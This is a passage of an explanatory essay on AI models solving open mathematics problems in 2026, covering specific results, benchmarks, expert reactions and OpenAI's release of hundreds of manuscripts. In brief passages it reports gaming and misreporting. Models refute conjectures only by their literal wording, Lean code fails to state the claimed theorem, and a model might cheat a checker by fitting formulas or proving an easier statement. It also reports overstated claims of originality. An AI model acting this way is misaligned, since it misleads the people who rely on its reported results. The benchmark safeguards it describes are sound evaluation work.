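| (C, P, Q) → (C, P/C, Q/C²) | 1/C³ |

The product is 2γ³x³/C³, which is 2. Alpöge lists the outputs in the opposite order, which changes the sign, so his determinant is −2 everywhere.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and proved that adding variables the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. The conjecture is still open for two variables, where earlier work had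 confirmed it for polynomials of degree up to 100.

### Where the map comes from

The substitutions also explain why three points share one image. As w varies, the point (4w − 3w², w² − w³) traces a curve in the plane. (P, Q) is a point on the tangent line at w, and γ fixes its position along that line. Given P and Q, the parameter w must satisfy

w³ − 2w² + Pw − 2Q = 0

This cubic usually has three roots, so three tangents pass through a typical point. Two of them merge only when the point is on the curve, where γ = 0, and dividing by powers of C sends exactly those cases to infinity. The resulting map has an inverse near every point but is still three-to-one. Gao calls the mechanism "strikingly classical".

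Searching for such a map by adjusting coefficients looks hopeless. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, points out that the determinant of a general map of this degree has about 1,300 coefficients that would all have to vanish. A general map of degree seven in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three outputs.

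Someone who knows where to start can reach the example by a much shorter route. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how a person could have found it. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs can be a product of two non-constant polynomials, but f₃ is the product of x and 2 − 3xy − x²z. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) therefore starts from a simple product, x(1 + xy + x²z) = x + x²y + x³z, and looks for two more outputs that make the determinant constant. He makes the simplest choice at every step until only one unknown, λ, remains, with 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The solution, λ = −2/3, gives Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

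Every step uses elementary algebra, but van den Essen had already seen the answer. He admits that extending a polynomial of this kind to three dimensions had seemed too much to hope for.

It is much less clear how Claude found the map. Ramos and colleagues say the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. That is too little information to judge how autonomously Claude worked. One guess, published on Schneier on Security, is that the model combined a trained intuition with a lot of computation.

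The answer was new, and a method soon followed. The next day Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples, and Gao has since extended the tangent construction to higher dimensions. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (De Bondt, 2026) gives a counterexample in 90 variables in which every output is a variable plus the cube of a linear expression. Earlier mathematicians had reduced the whole problem to this form. But Alpöge had posted only a formula, and people had to work out the reusable idea behind it. There was no new concept, since Keller's 1939 question had already determined what kind of object would count as a counterexample.

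### The first non-sofic group

OpenAI's ten results appeared on 1 August and range from sphere packing to quantum computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of Astra, the model family that later completed Mizuno's proof. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and it then wrote a Lean version of each proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean code contains no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing step.

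The result in group theory answers a question that goes back to Mikhail Gromov's work in 1999. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The integers under addition are an easy case. If a million points are arranged in a circle, the integer k can stand for moving every point k places round. Moving 3 places and then 5 is the same as moving 8, and different small numbers send each point to different places. For harder groups, these two properties may fail at a small fraction of the points, as long as that fraction can be made as small as one wants.

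Every group anyone had managed to test was sofic. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó had proved several general conjectures for sofic groups (Rényi Institute, 2026), so a proof that all groups are sofic would have proved those conjectures for every group.

The proof relies on Thompson's group V, whose members rearrange infinite strings of 0s and 1s by changing how they begin. One member, for example, changes an initial 00 to 0, 01 to 10, and 1 to 11. A finite list of rules determines V. If a finite group contained an exact copy of a large enough part of V's multiplication table, the copied members would satisfy the same rules, and the finite group would contain a simplified image of V. But V is infinite and simple, so its only images are V itself and the group with one member. Therefore, no finite group can contain such a copy.

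This does not rule out approximate copies, and V alone gives no contradiction. The proof therefore pairs V with a group that has property (T), a strong form of rigidity. Gábor Kun proved in 2016 that any good finite approximation to such a group splits, after tiny changes, into separate expanders, or highly connected networks. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom proved that if the approximation is a single expander, finite groups can copy any group that commutes with the rigid one. But their theorem does not cover approximations with many expanders, which are the usual case.

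Astra's key proposition makes it possible to match up the expanders and pick one to which the 2019 theorem applies, provided that the rigid group sits inside a larger one in a particular way. Some members of the larger group must shrink the rigid group into itself, and one of them must also move V inside it. If the larger group were sofic, finite groups could copy V, which is impossible, so the larger group is not sofic.

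Astra still had to find a suitable group. Groups like V shrink into themselves naturally but almost never have property (T). Astra used matrices whose entries come from a Leavitt algebra, which also acts on strings of 0s and 1s. A 2010 theorem guarantees that these matrix groups have property (T). Two mathematicians had independently noticed the link between Leavitt algebras and V by 2004.

#### Whose idea was it?

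Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, posted another construction on the evening of the announcement. It keeps Astra's proposition but replaces the Leavitt algebra with fairly standard tools that he already knew. Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, therefore considers the proposition the main novelty, more for its statement than its proof. He writes that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the proposition but might not have thought to state it. There are countless ways to strengthen the 2019 theorem, and many are false or useless. AI models have the time to "throw things at the wall and see what sticks".

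Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Within a week he and Kun used the proposition to construct more non-sofic groups. In *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, Sandhu and Thom (2026) later found a non-sofic group among the hyperbolic groups, a large and well-studied class, with the help of another construction by OpenAI. The proposition is a new method by the test set out earlier, and here the model itself supplied the reusable statement.

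OpenAI's announcement made the result look more independent than it was. OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, then withdrew the claim two days later. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the sphere-packing proof presents an argument from his 2016 paper as new, and accused OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

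Thom has also asked publicly whether his private ChatGPT sessions were in the training data for the model that produced the proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports OpenAI's reply that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the relevant work before publication. Thom considers that reply misleading. If the sessions were in the training data, the proof is weaker evidence of the model's originality.

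### Avoiding triangles with many colours

If lines join every two of N points and each line has one of k colours, some triangle must have all its sides in one colour once N is large enough. The Ramsey number R(3, 3, …, 3), with k threes, is the smallest such N. For two colours it is 6. Five points are not enough, because colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue leaves no triangle with all its sides in one colour.

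The question is how fast this number grows with k. Joining two copies of a colouring with lines in a new colour doubles the number of points. Joining five copies in the pentagon pattern takes two new colours and multiplies the number of points by 5, a factor of about 2.24 per colour. Better constructions existed, but in all of them the number of points grew only exponentially, by a bounded factor per colour. The classical upper bound grows roughly like k!, so its factor per colour keeps increasing.

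Astra proved that the number is at least (c·k^(1/3)/log k)^k for some constant c. The quantity in brackets increases without bound as k grows, so the number grows faster than exponentially. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see anyone settle this question in his lifetime.

*Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential* (Steiner, 2026) describes the construction, which works in stages. At each stage the points form blocks, and each block has a palette of colours that are forbidden for lines inside it. Those lines repeat the previous stage's colouring in the remaining colours. A line between two blocks gets a colour that is in exactly one of their palettes. A triangle with corners in three different blocks therefore can't be a single colour, because no colour can be in exactly one palette of every pair.

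That leaves triangles with two corners, u and u′, in one block and the third, v, in another. To prevent these, the construction gives each point a label for every colour, and lines of a given colour only join points whose labels for that colour differ. It then colours the lines from v so that if uv and u′v have the same colour, either that colour is in the palette of the block containing u and u′, or u and u′ have the same label for it. Either way, the line between u and u′ has a different colour.

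The rule for choosing those colours comes from a puzzle about hats. Two players each wear a red or blue hat and see only the other's. If one guesses that the hats match and the other guesses that they differ, exactly one of them is right. With more colours, each player needs a row of hats, but some strategy still guarantees at least one correct guess. In the construction, the labels are the hats, and the position of a correct guess determines the colour of the line.

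As far as the published accounts show, nobody had used hat guessing for this problem. Steiner's paper, which appeared three days after the announcement, extends the result from triangles to all longer cycles with an odd number of sides. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found that proof autonomously, and Steiner claims no part in its ideas. *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers* (2026) applies the extension to another problem in graph theory. The technique is evidently reusable, though a model was the first to reuse it. The palettes and labels are clever devices inside a proof, and it is too early to call them new concepts.

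### Gowers on examples and search

On 12 August Gowers noted that almost all of the most famous problems LLMs had settled, including the unit distance conjecture, needed an example or a counterexample. He claimed that the strongest theorems models had proved were mostly not on the level of the strongest counterexamples, but he did not conclude that models cannot prove general theorems. At least five of OpenAI's ten results are general theorems, including one on the largest possible volume of a certain kind of convex body in every dimension.

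Gowers rejects the obvious explanation that models are good at statements beginning with "there is", because logical form is a poor guide to what a mathematician is looking for. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that *there is* a number N beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but nobody calls it an example. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a statement of very similar form, that in every dimension there are two normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) that differ about as much as a known limit allows. Everyone regards that as an example, because the difficulty was to find two strange spaces, whereas Vinogradov had to deal with an arbitrary large number.

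Ordinary proofs also involve looking for things that exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. And whether an example counts as a *counter*example depends on what people believed before. Gowers doubts that many experts were convinced that all groups are sofic. When he once worked on the Ramsey problem, he was trying to prove what turned out to be true.

His own explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after a very large number of failures. These strengths suit some ways of finding examples better than others. Trying standard examples one after another, choosing an object at random, or building one piece by piece to meet a list of easy conditions takes knowledge and patience. It is harder to leave an object unspecified and work out from the proof what it must be like, or to use a failed guess to make a better one, because these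 methods require a sense of whether the work is making progress.

That sense matters because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each step offers 10 plausible moves and the solution is 6 steps away, so there are a million paths. If 10,000 agents each need ten minutes per path, they can try all of them in about 17 hours. If the solution is 12 steps away, there are a trillion paths, and the same agents need about 1,900 years.

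If a mathematician can tell at each step which 8 of the 10 moves are hopeless, only 2¹², or 4,096, of the trillion paths remain. At ten minutes each, one person could try them all in about 17 working weeks. But this pruning has to be accurate. With a 5 per cent chance of discarding the right move at each step, the chance of still having the solution after 12 steps is only 54 per cent.

Gowers uses the word "nose" for this ability to prune, and doubts that current models have it to the degree that good mathematicians do. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often gave him approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also offer a claimed reduction to a narrower question instead of an answer. He found this encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

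Gowers gives two reasons why larger models may not automatically learn to sense which directions are promising. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contains few examples of someone deciding which direction to abandon. And a system that can run a huge search has less need to narrow it. People learn this skill mostly by doing research, he adds, but models now get a version of that experience too, since developers train them on the models' own successful and failed attempts. He suggests also penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends.

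The evidence that these proofs came from large searches is indirect. Fournier-Facio's remark about throwing things at the wall supports the idea, as do the reactions of the many experts who were amazed by a proof and then decided that a small hint would have been enough. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a model-written account of how each of the ten proofs came about, includes long detours and failed approaches. But OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost only about $2,000, or roughly $200 per problem, so the searches were hardly enormous unless that figure leaves out most of the failures. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each.

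### The cap set test

Gowers says he would be convinced that models had overcome this weakness if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem. Before 2016, the best upper bound on the size of a cap set was only slightly better than 3ⁿ, the number of all possible lists. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt, building on work by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ with a proof of a few pages. Gowers recalls that the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and that many people then rushed to find other uses for it.

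The method he has in mind should seem beautiful and natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident. The tangent-line picture makes the Jacobian map look natural, but people supplied that explanation, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much luck went into finding the map. Astra's proposition about expanders probably comes closer to what he describes. It is a short statement with immediate consequences, though it extends the 2019 theorem using methods experts recognised.

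Gowers himself points out the test's obvious weakness, which is that a surprising idea may already be in the training data because a person worked it out earlier. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that the argument over any proof with a surprising idea will be about whether the idea came from the training data. Gowers would like to see experiments that test which kinds of problem weaker models can solve when they are trained on less of the literature.

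The essay on Schneier on Security, also from August, reaches a similar conclusion but sorts the results differently. It puts the Jacobian map among the counterexamples and the unit distance result among the new uses of known techniques, although that result is also a counterexample. The categories overlap because one describes what a proof shows and the other describes how it works. The essay's more useful observation is that by August no AI had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Its authors expect that to change "sooner rather than later".

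Some specialists saw more originality in the details than such a summary suggests. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum complexity, studied Astra's proof that playing many copies of a two-player quantum game at once makes winning them all exponentially unlikely. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says the crux of the proof is a step that aligns a whole family of quantum states, and he asks to hear from any expert who finds the calculations familiar. He is annoyed that the manuscript spends pages on routine preparation and then presents this step as if it were obvious. A reader who skimmed the paper could easily take the proof for recombination.

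The algebraic geometer Aaron Pixton reports in *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026) that LLMs seem to have trouble with many of the problems he works on, which ask for "a good formula for X" instead of a proof or disproof. The Jacobian, sofic and Ramsey problems all had a precise statement to prove or disprove, whereas Ramanujan's series for 1/π did not settle any such statement.

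## How often models succeed across many open problems

OpenAI described the ten results it announced in August as a selection. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve with similar resources. Without that number, readers cannot work out the model's success rate. It could have solved half of about 20 problems or 1 in 400 of about 4,000.

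In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) points out two more gaps in such announcements. People may have steered the search with unpublished prompts. Companies also seldom run several models on the same problems, so a new result doesn't show whether an older model could have found it too.

A success rate is meaningful only if someone chose the list of problems before the models tried them. Several such lists now exist, and success rates on them range from under 10 per cent to over 60 per cent, largely because the problems are so different.

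### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines how models do on ordinary conjectures. Its collection, Open-Conjecture, takes them from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. GPT-5 Mini, a small model, removed statements that a paper had already proved or mentioned only as background, and GPT-5.4 rechecked the rest, leaving 1,924 conjectures in the June version. The researchers chose 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

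Each conjecture went through up to three rounds. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol was given the whole paper and web search, told to prove or refute the conjecture, and allowed to answer "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved ones, starting from the earlier attempt, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever was left. The median attempt cost less than $2 in every round.

The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, giving candidate solutions for just over 60 per cent of the conjectures. No expert checked any of them. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution reviewed it, and 84 per cent passed. The copy may miss the same errors as the original, and Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

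Some of the counterexamples also refute only the literal wording of a conjecture. One model refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another offered a graph with one point and called it a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who made these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases but didn't say so. The models' responses often seemed to reflect this, because they also suggested amendments to the conjecture that would exclude the counterexample.

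Fresh copies of the models also rated how original each counterexample was. They rated about 60 per cent of those from the first two rounds "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them, and the rest as standard variations on such examples. They rated five of the six from the third round as needing a non-obvious choice. No counterexample that passed the check appears to have received the top grade, which was for an object that nobody could reduce to known ingredients.

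The proofs also varied in originality. Nine dealt with conjectures that later preprints had settled, although three of those nine contained their own argument. Others followed almost immediately from known theorems.

Counterexamples outnumbered proofs by about 1.3:1 overall, but the ratio varied by round, from 49:33 in the first to 6:11 in the last. Nobody has seriously worked on many of the conjectures in recent papers, so checking the standard examples is enough to refute the weakest. After that, proofs became more common than counterexamples. The numbers are small, but a surplus of counterexamples seems to depend largely on which conjectures people choose to test.

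Jenne and colleagues also counted the definitions that models introduced, which bears on whether models produce new concepts. There were none in 340 of 410 responses, or in 47 of the 55 proofs. This is a crude measure, since a definition inside a proof may only be shorthand. The count also lacks a human comparison, and a mathematician proving a modest conjecture may not need a new definition either.

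### Problems whose answers a program can check

HorizonMath, which Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, introduce, does without reviewers by including only problems whose answers a program can check. There are 113 of them. Some ask for an object that beats a published record, and some for an object that nobody has found at all. Most ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate approximately. One such number is

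I₀ = (4√2/π) × ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ × (2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)) dz

which is about 1.77425. K is the elliptic integral behind Ramanujan's series for 1/π, here as a function of the square of the modulus, and E is a close relative.

The model answers with a short program. A verifier runs it and compares the result with a reference value to as many as 20 digits, while a language model checks for cheating, such as calculating the integral numerically instead of giving a formula. The prompt shows at most five significant digits of the reference value, to discourage the model from fitting a formula to the number, which is probably similar to how Ramanujan found 1103.

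Most of the leading models scored below 10 per cent. Even those scores may overstate their success on open problems, because the list includes some problems with known answers for calibration. Six answers were new, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol. The verifier can fully confirm a new record or a new object, but a formula that matches to 20 digits is still only a very good conjecture.

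The design is limited because people choose the type of candidate for every problem, as they did for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. A model that invented a new concept to reach an answer would also get the same score as one that tried a million formulas.

The research organisation Epoch AI has a similar list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of 50 problems supplied by working mathematicians. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, reports that it estimates 10 to 40 per cent of them have no solution of the required form, so a score on a list like this has no clear maximum. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

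### Conjectures about integer sequences

Adamczewski's own benchmark, OEIS Open, avoids this by asking for proofs in Lean. Its problems come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database that records conjectures about its sequences. In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini select 500 of 2,649 open conjectures from the database and translate them into Lean. Gemini chose conjectures that looked interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. A model succeeds if it proves either the conjecture or its negation.

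Lean checks proofs strictly, provided the model cannot interfere. Adamczewski's set-up therefore compiles and checks each proof in environments sealed off from the model, and compares the statement with a clean copy in case the model has proved something easier.

With $50 to spend on each conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 30 per cent. GPT-5.5 settled 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent. AlphaProof Nexus, the much more elaborate system that Tsoukalas and colleagues had built for the job, settled 44, or 9 per cent. On a random subset of 100, with $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol 43. Spending ten times as much raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, and the rate showed no sign of levelling off.

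Adamczewski also let some of the models search 476,000 mathematics papers, which made no difference to their scores. This is weak evidence about whether models only recombine the literature. The models had presumably learned much of it in training, so searching it might not have helped them even if recombining is all they do.

Nearly all of these are new answers, and Lean guarantees that the proofs are right, but some of the translated statements are probably wrong, which tends to make them too easy. Most of the questions are minor. For 47 per cent of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry lists no links or references. More than a third come from Zhi-Wei Sun, whose series turned out to be equivalent to Ramanujan's series for 4/π. Adamczewski did not try to rate how original the proofs were.

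### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI then published results on a far harder list. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model began training on 28 August and by 21 September had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. August's announcement had not included the number attempted.

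The success rate is roughly 9 per cent (372 of 4,000 problems) if any progress counts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. About 234 problems are therefore fully solved, just under 6 per cent of the 4,000. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent, possibly on an easier list.

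The 6 per cent success rate is well below the 44 per cent on OEIS Open, but these problems are far more important. By Leech and colleagues' count, the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics (as ranked by AI systems), and at least three are of Fields Medal standard.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000. Gowers had attributed the summer's results partly to the models' ability to keep going after a huge number of failures. An agent can fail many times in three hours, but this is a far smaller search than one with 10,000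 agents, so the model must have been fairly good at choosing what to try.

Gowers had also noticed that nearly all the most famous results in August were examples or counterexamples. The October release weakens that pattern, because only 78 of its 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples and most of the others were proofs of general statements. Gangloff's claim was narrower. It covered only cases where the system chose its own target, whereas people chose the problems for this release.

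#### Withdrawals and Lean code

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

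The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, so articles about the release give different totals. Lower figures, such as 706, presumably reflect later changes to the collection.

Lean would have caught a sign error, but not every proof had been checked in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results with Lean proofs, about 42 per cent of the 719 papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in computer science, combinatorics and logic, quotes OpenAI's warning in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The Xena Project found that in some of the papers that do have Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem.

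Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first impressions, the group theorist Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The figure of 4,000 addresses part of this complaint. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the attempts because the model is unreleased, and the problems are not a random sample because OpenAI chose them.

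### What mathematicians thought of the best papers

Mathematicians were astonished, mainly by how many important problems had been solved at once. Xiaolei Wu woke up on holiday to find that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in the field. One was whether Thompson's group F, a smaller relative of the group V in Astra's non-sofic construction, has a property called amenability. The answer is no. Wu had asked ChatGPT that question many times without success. Wilton, who cared about at least a dozen of the problems, saw at a glance that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and expected checking them to take months.

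Probably the most important paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how evenly the primes are spread. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of this strip, and the region narrows farther from the real axis. The paper proves in 199 pages that no zeros have real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none of those in the strip have real part below 1/8. It does the same for the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of related functions. A Lean proof confirms the result, and its formal statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for error in how the theorem is stated.

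Tim Santens had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari, a number theorist, wrote that nobody had imagined getting so far without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. However, Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the originality of the method. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after a series of divisibility tests, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. Four other papers in the release cite the result.

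Another paper deals with equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3 and y = 5. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions remained open. The obvious way to extend the 1970 result was to find a formula of a certain type that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof for fractions does not need such a formula. It depends on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

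#### Sauer's trick

Roman Sauer's reaction is the most useful for judging whether this is recombination. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems mix over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another paper. The model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems in the release, numbers 207 and 335, which Sauer thinks could hardly be further apart.

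This is recombination, since both the objects and the method were already in the literature. Sauer nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. He also remarked that mathematicians are supposed to have only a few tricks each, which they apply again and again. If he had solved both problems himself with the same trick, nobody would have called it mere recombination. Both answers are new, but at least three experts already knew the technique.

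#### Landau–Siegel zeros

The release also contains a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be zeros of certain L-functions with imaginary part 0 and real part very close to 1, about as far as possible from the expected 1/2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Andrew Granville and others had spent decades trying to rule them out. The result about 7/8 already implies that there are none, but Granville found this proof more emotional because ruling out these zeros was what he had really tried to do.

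Within a month, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford got one by talking to Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Terence Tao called that proof "particularly elegant." Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, tried to use more elementary classical tools, which shortened the proof to three pages.

Specialists had missed this three-page proof for decades. In that respect it resembles the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which Gowers had named as the kind of proof that would change his mind about the models. Because the proof uses elementary tools, others are more likely to be able to learn the method and use it elsewhere, which is the test for a new method. The elementary tools also make it harder to argue that the model needed any mathematics people did not have.

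### Attempts to measure novelty

Asking experts is the best way to judge novelty, but also the slowest. First Proof used 30 specialists for 39 solutions. At that ratio, grading 722 papers would take about 555 specialists, many of them from fields with only a few dozen people. Several groups have therefore tried to automate at least part of the work.

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes AViD Journal, a program that translates a mathematics paper's theorems into Lean and judges whether they are new. It first looks for each theorem in Mathlib and in two indexes with more than 17 million entries combined, where a language model decides whether a similar statement is equivalent. It then gives Lean's automatic proof commands 10 to 30 seconds each to prove the theorem, and counts it as trivial if one succeeds.

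The program can also compare the new proof with an existing one by the earlier results each uses. The distance between the proofs is 1 minus the fraction of all these results that appear in both. If one proof uses results a, b, c and d and the other uses c, d and e, they share 2 of the 5 results, so the distance is 0.6.

This measure would score a pure recombination of known proofs as very original, and recombinations are exactly the cases people argue about. Suppose one known proof uses ten results from geometry, another uses ten from ergodic theory, and a new proof takes five from each. The new proof and either old one use 15 different results between them and share 5, so the distance between them is about 0.67. Porto's experiments on real papers translated only the statements, not the proofs, so they did not use this part of the program.

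Porto tested the rest on papers that their authors had withdrawn because someone else had the result first. The test exposed weaknesses that a better program would not remove. Here too, a Lean statement could compile without matching the original theorem, and the earlier results tended to predate online preprints, so the indexes did not contain them.

#### A test with freshly made problems

*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) generates problems that no model can have seen, rather than judging finished papers. Its goal is to measure "valid creativity", which means producing a solution that is both original and provably correct.

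Their problems are about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members into a member of the set. The operation need not obey any law, but in some magmas it does, for instance that x ◇ y always equals y ◇ x. A magma with only one member obeys every law, so the question is whether some larger magma also obeys a given law.

If a law holds in some finite magma with two or more members, a computer can find that magma by trying bigger and bigger tables. Xie and colleagues therefore keep only laws that rule this out. If a map from a finite set to itself never sends two members to the same place, it must reach every member. This isn't true of infinite sets. On 0, 1, 2, …, for example, the map n → n + 1 never sends two numbers to the same place, but it also never reaches 0. Each law in the test forces some map never to send two members to the same place. An automated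 prover then shows that if the map also reached every member, all the members would have to be equal. So no finite magma with two or more members can obey the law.

Either the law forces all members to be equal even in infinite magmas, in which case a proof exists, or some infinite magma obeys the law and the solver has to construct one.

Conventional provers solved 2.2 per cent of the 4,141 laws in the pool, and twenty times as much computing raised that share by only 0.6 percentage points. The strongest language model that Xie and colleagues tested solved 14 per cent of the problems that require a proof and none of those that require an infinite magma.

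The score of zero is surprising because a model did construct the non-sofic group, which is also an infinite object that had to meet a strict condition. One explanation is that Astra could draw on a large literature about Thompson's groups and Leavitt algebras, while very few people have studied these laws. That would fit the view that models depend heavily on existing mathematics. But the tested models may also have been weaker than Astra or had less time. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can produce new answers, because the test specifies in advance that the solver must find a magma.

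#### Ideas already in the training data

Wang and colleagues argue that a correct answer to an unsolved problem has to be a real discovery, because no training data contains it. The answer will be new unless someone has overlooked an old solution, as OpenAI did with the Erdős problems in October 2025, but the idea behind it may have been in print for years as a step towards something else.

Sauer could identify the source of the model's trick because it was his own. If the trick had come from a forgotten paper of the 1950s, experts might well have credited the model with inventing it. Porto's program would have missed the source too, because it searches for earlier versions of a theorem, not earlier uses of an idea. A company could search its training data for passages that resemble a proof, but the same idea written in another field's notation might share almost no symbols with that proof.

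## Navier–Stokes, matrix multiplication and other major results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Specialists thought they knew where the idea came from, because very few people had worked on the strategy the proof seemed to follow. The result is formally another counterexample, a single flow that breaks down, but the flow takes more than 160 pages to build, while Alpöge's Jacobian map fits in 216 characters.

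### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation rules out compression of the fluid. The term (u·∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space, so a fast flow can make itself faster. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing out differences in speed.

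In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, has four versions, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Versions A and B say that a smooth flow without an outside force stays smooth forever, either in all of space or in a repeating pattern. C and D say that some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force stirs it within a bounded region. The fluid's speed becomes infinite at time 1, although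 its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The result holds for every positive viscosity.

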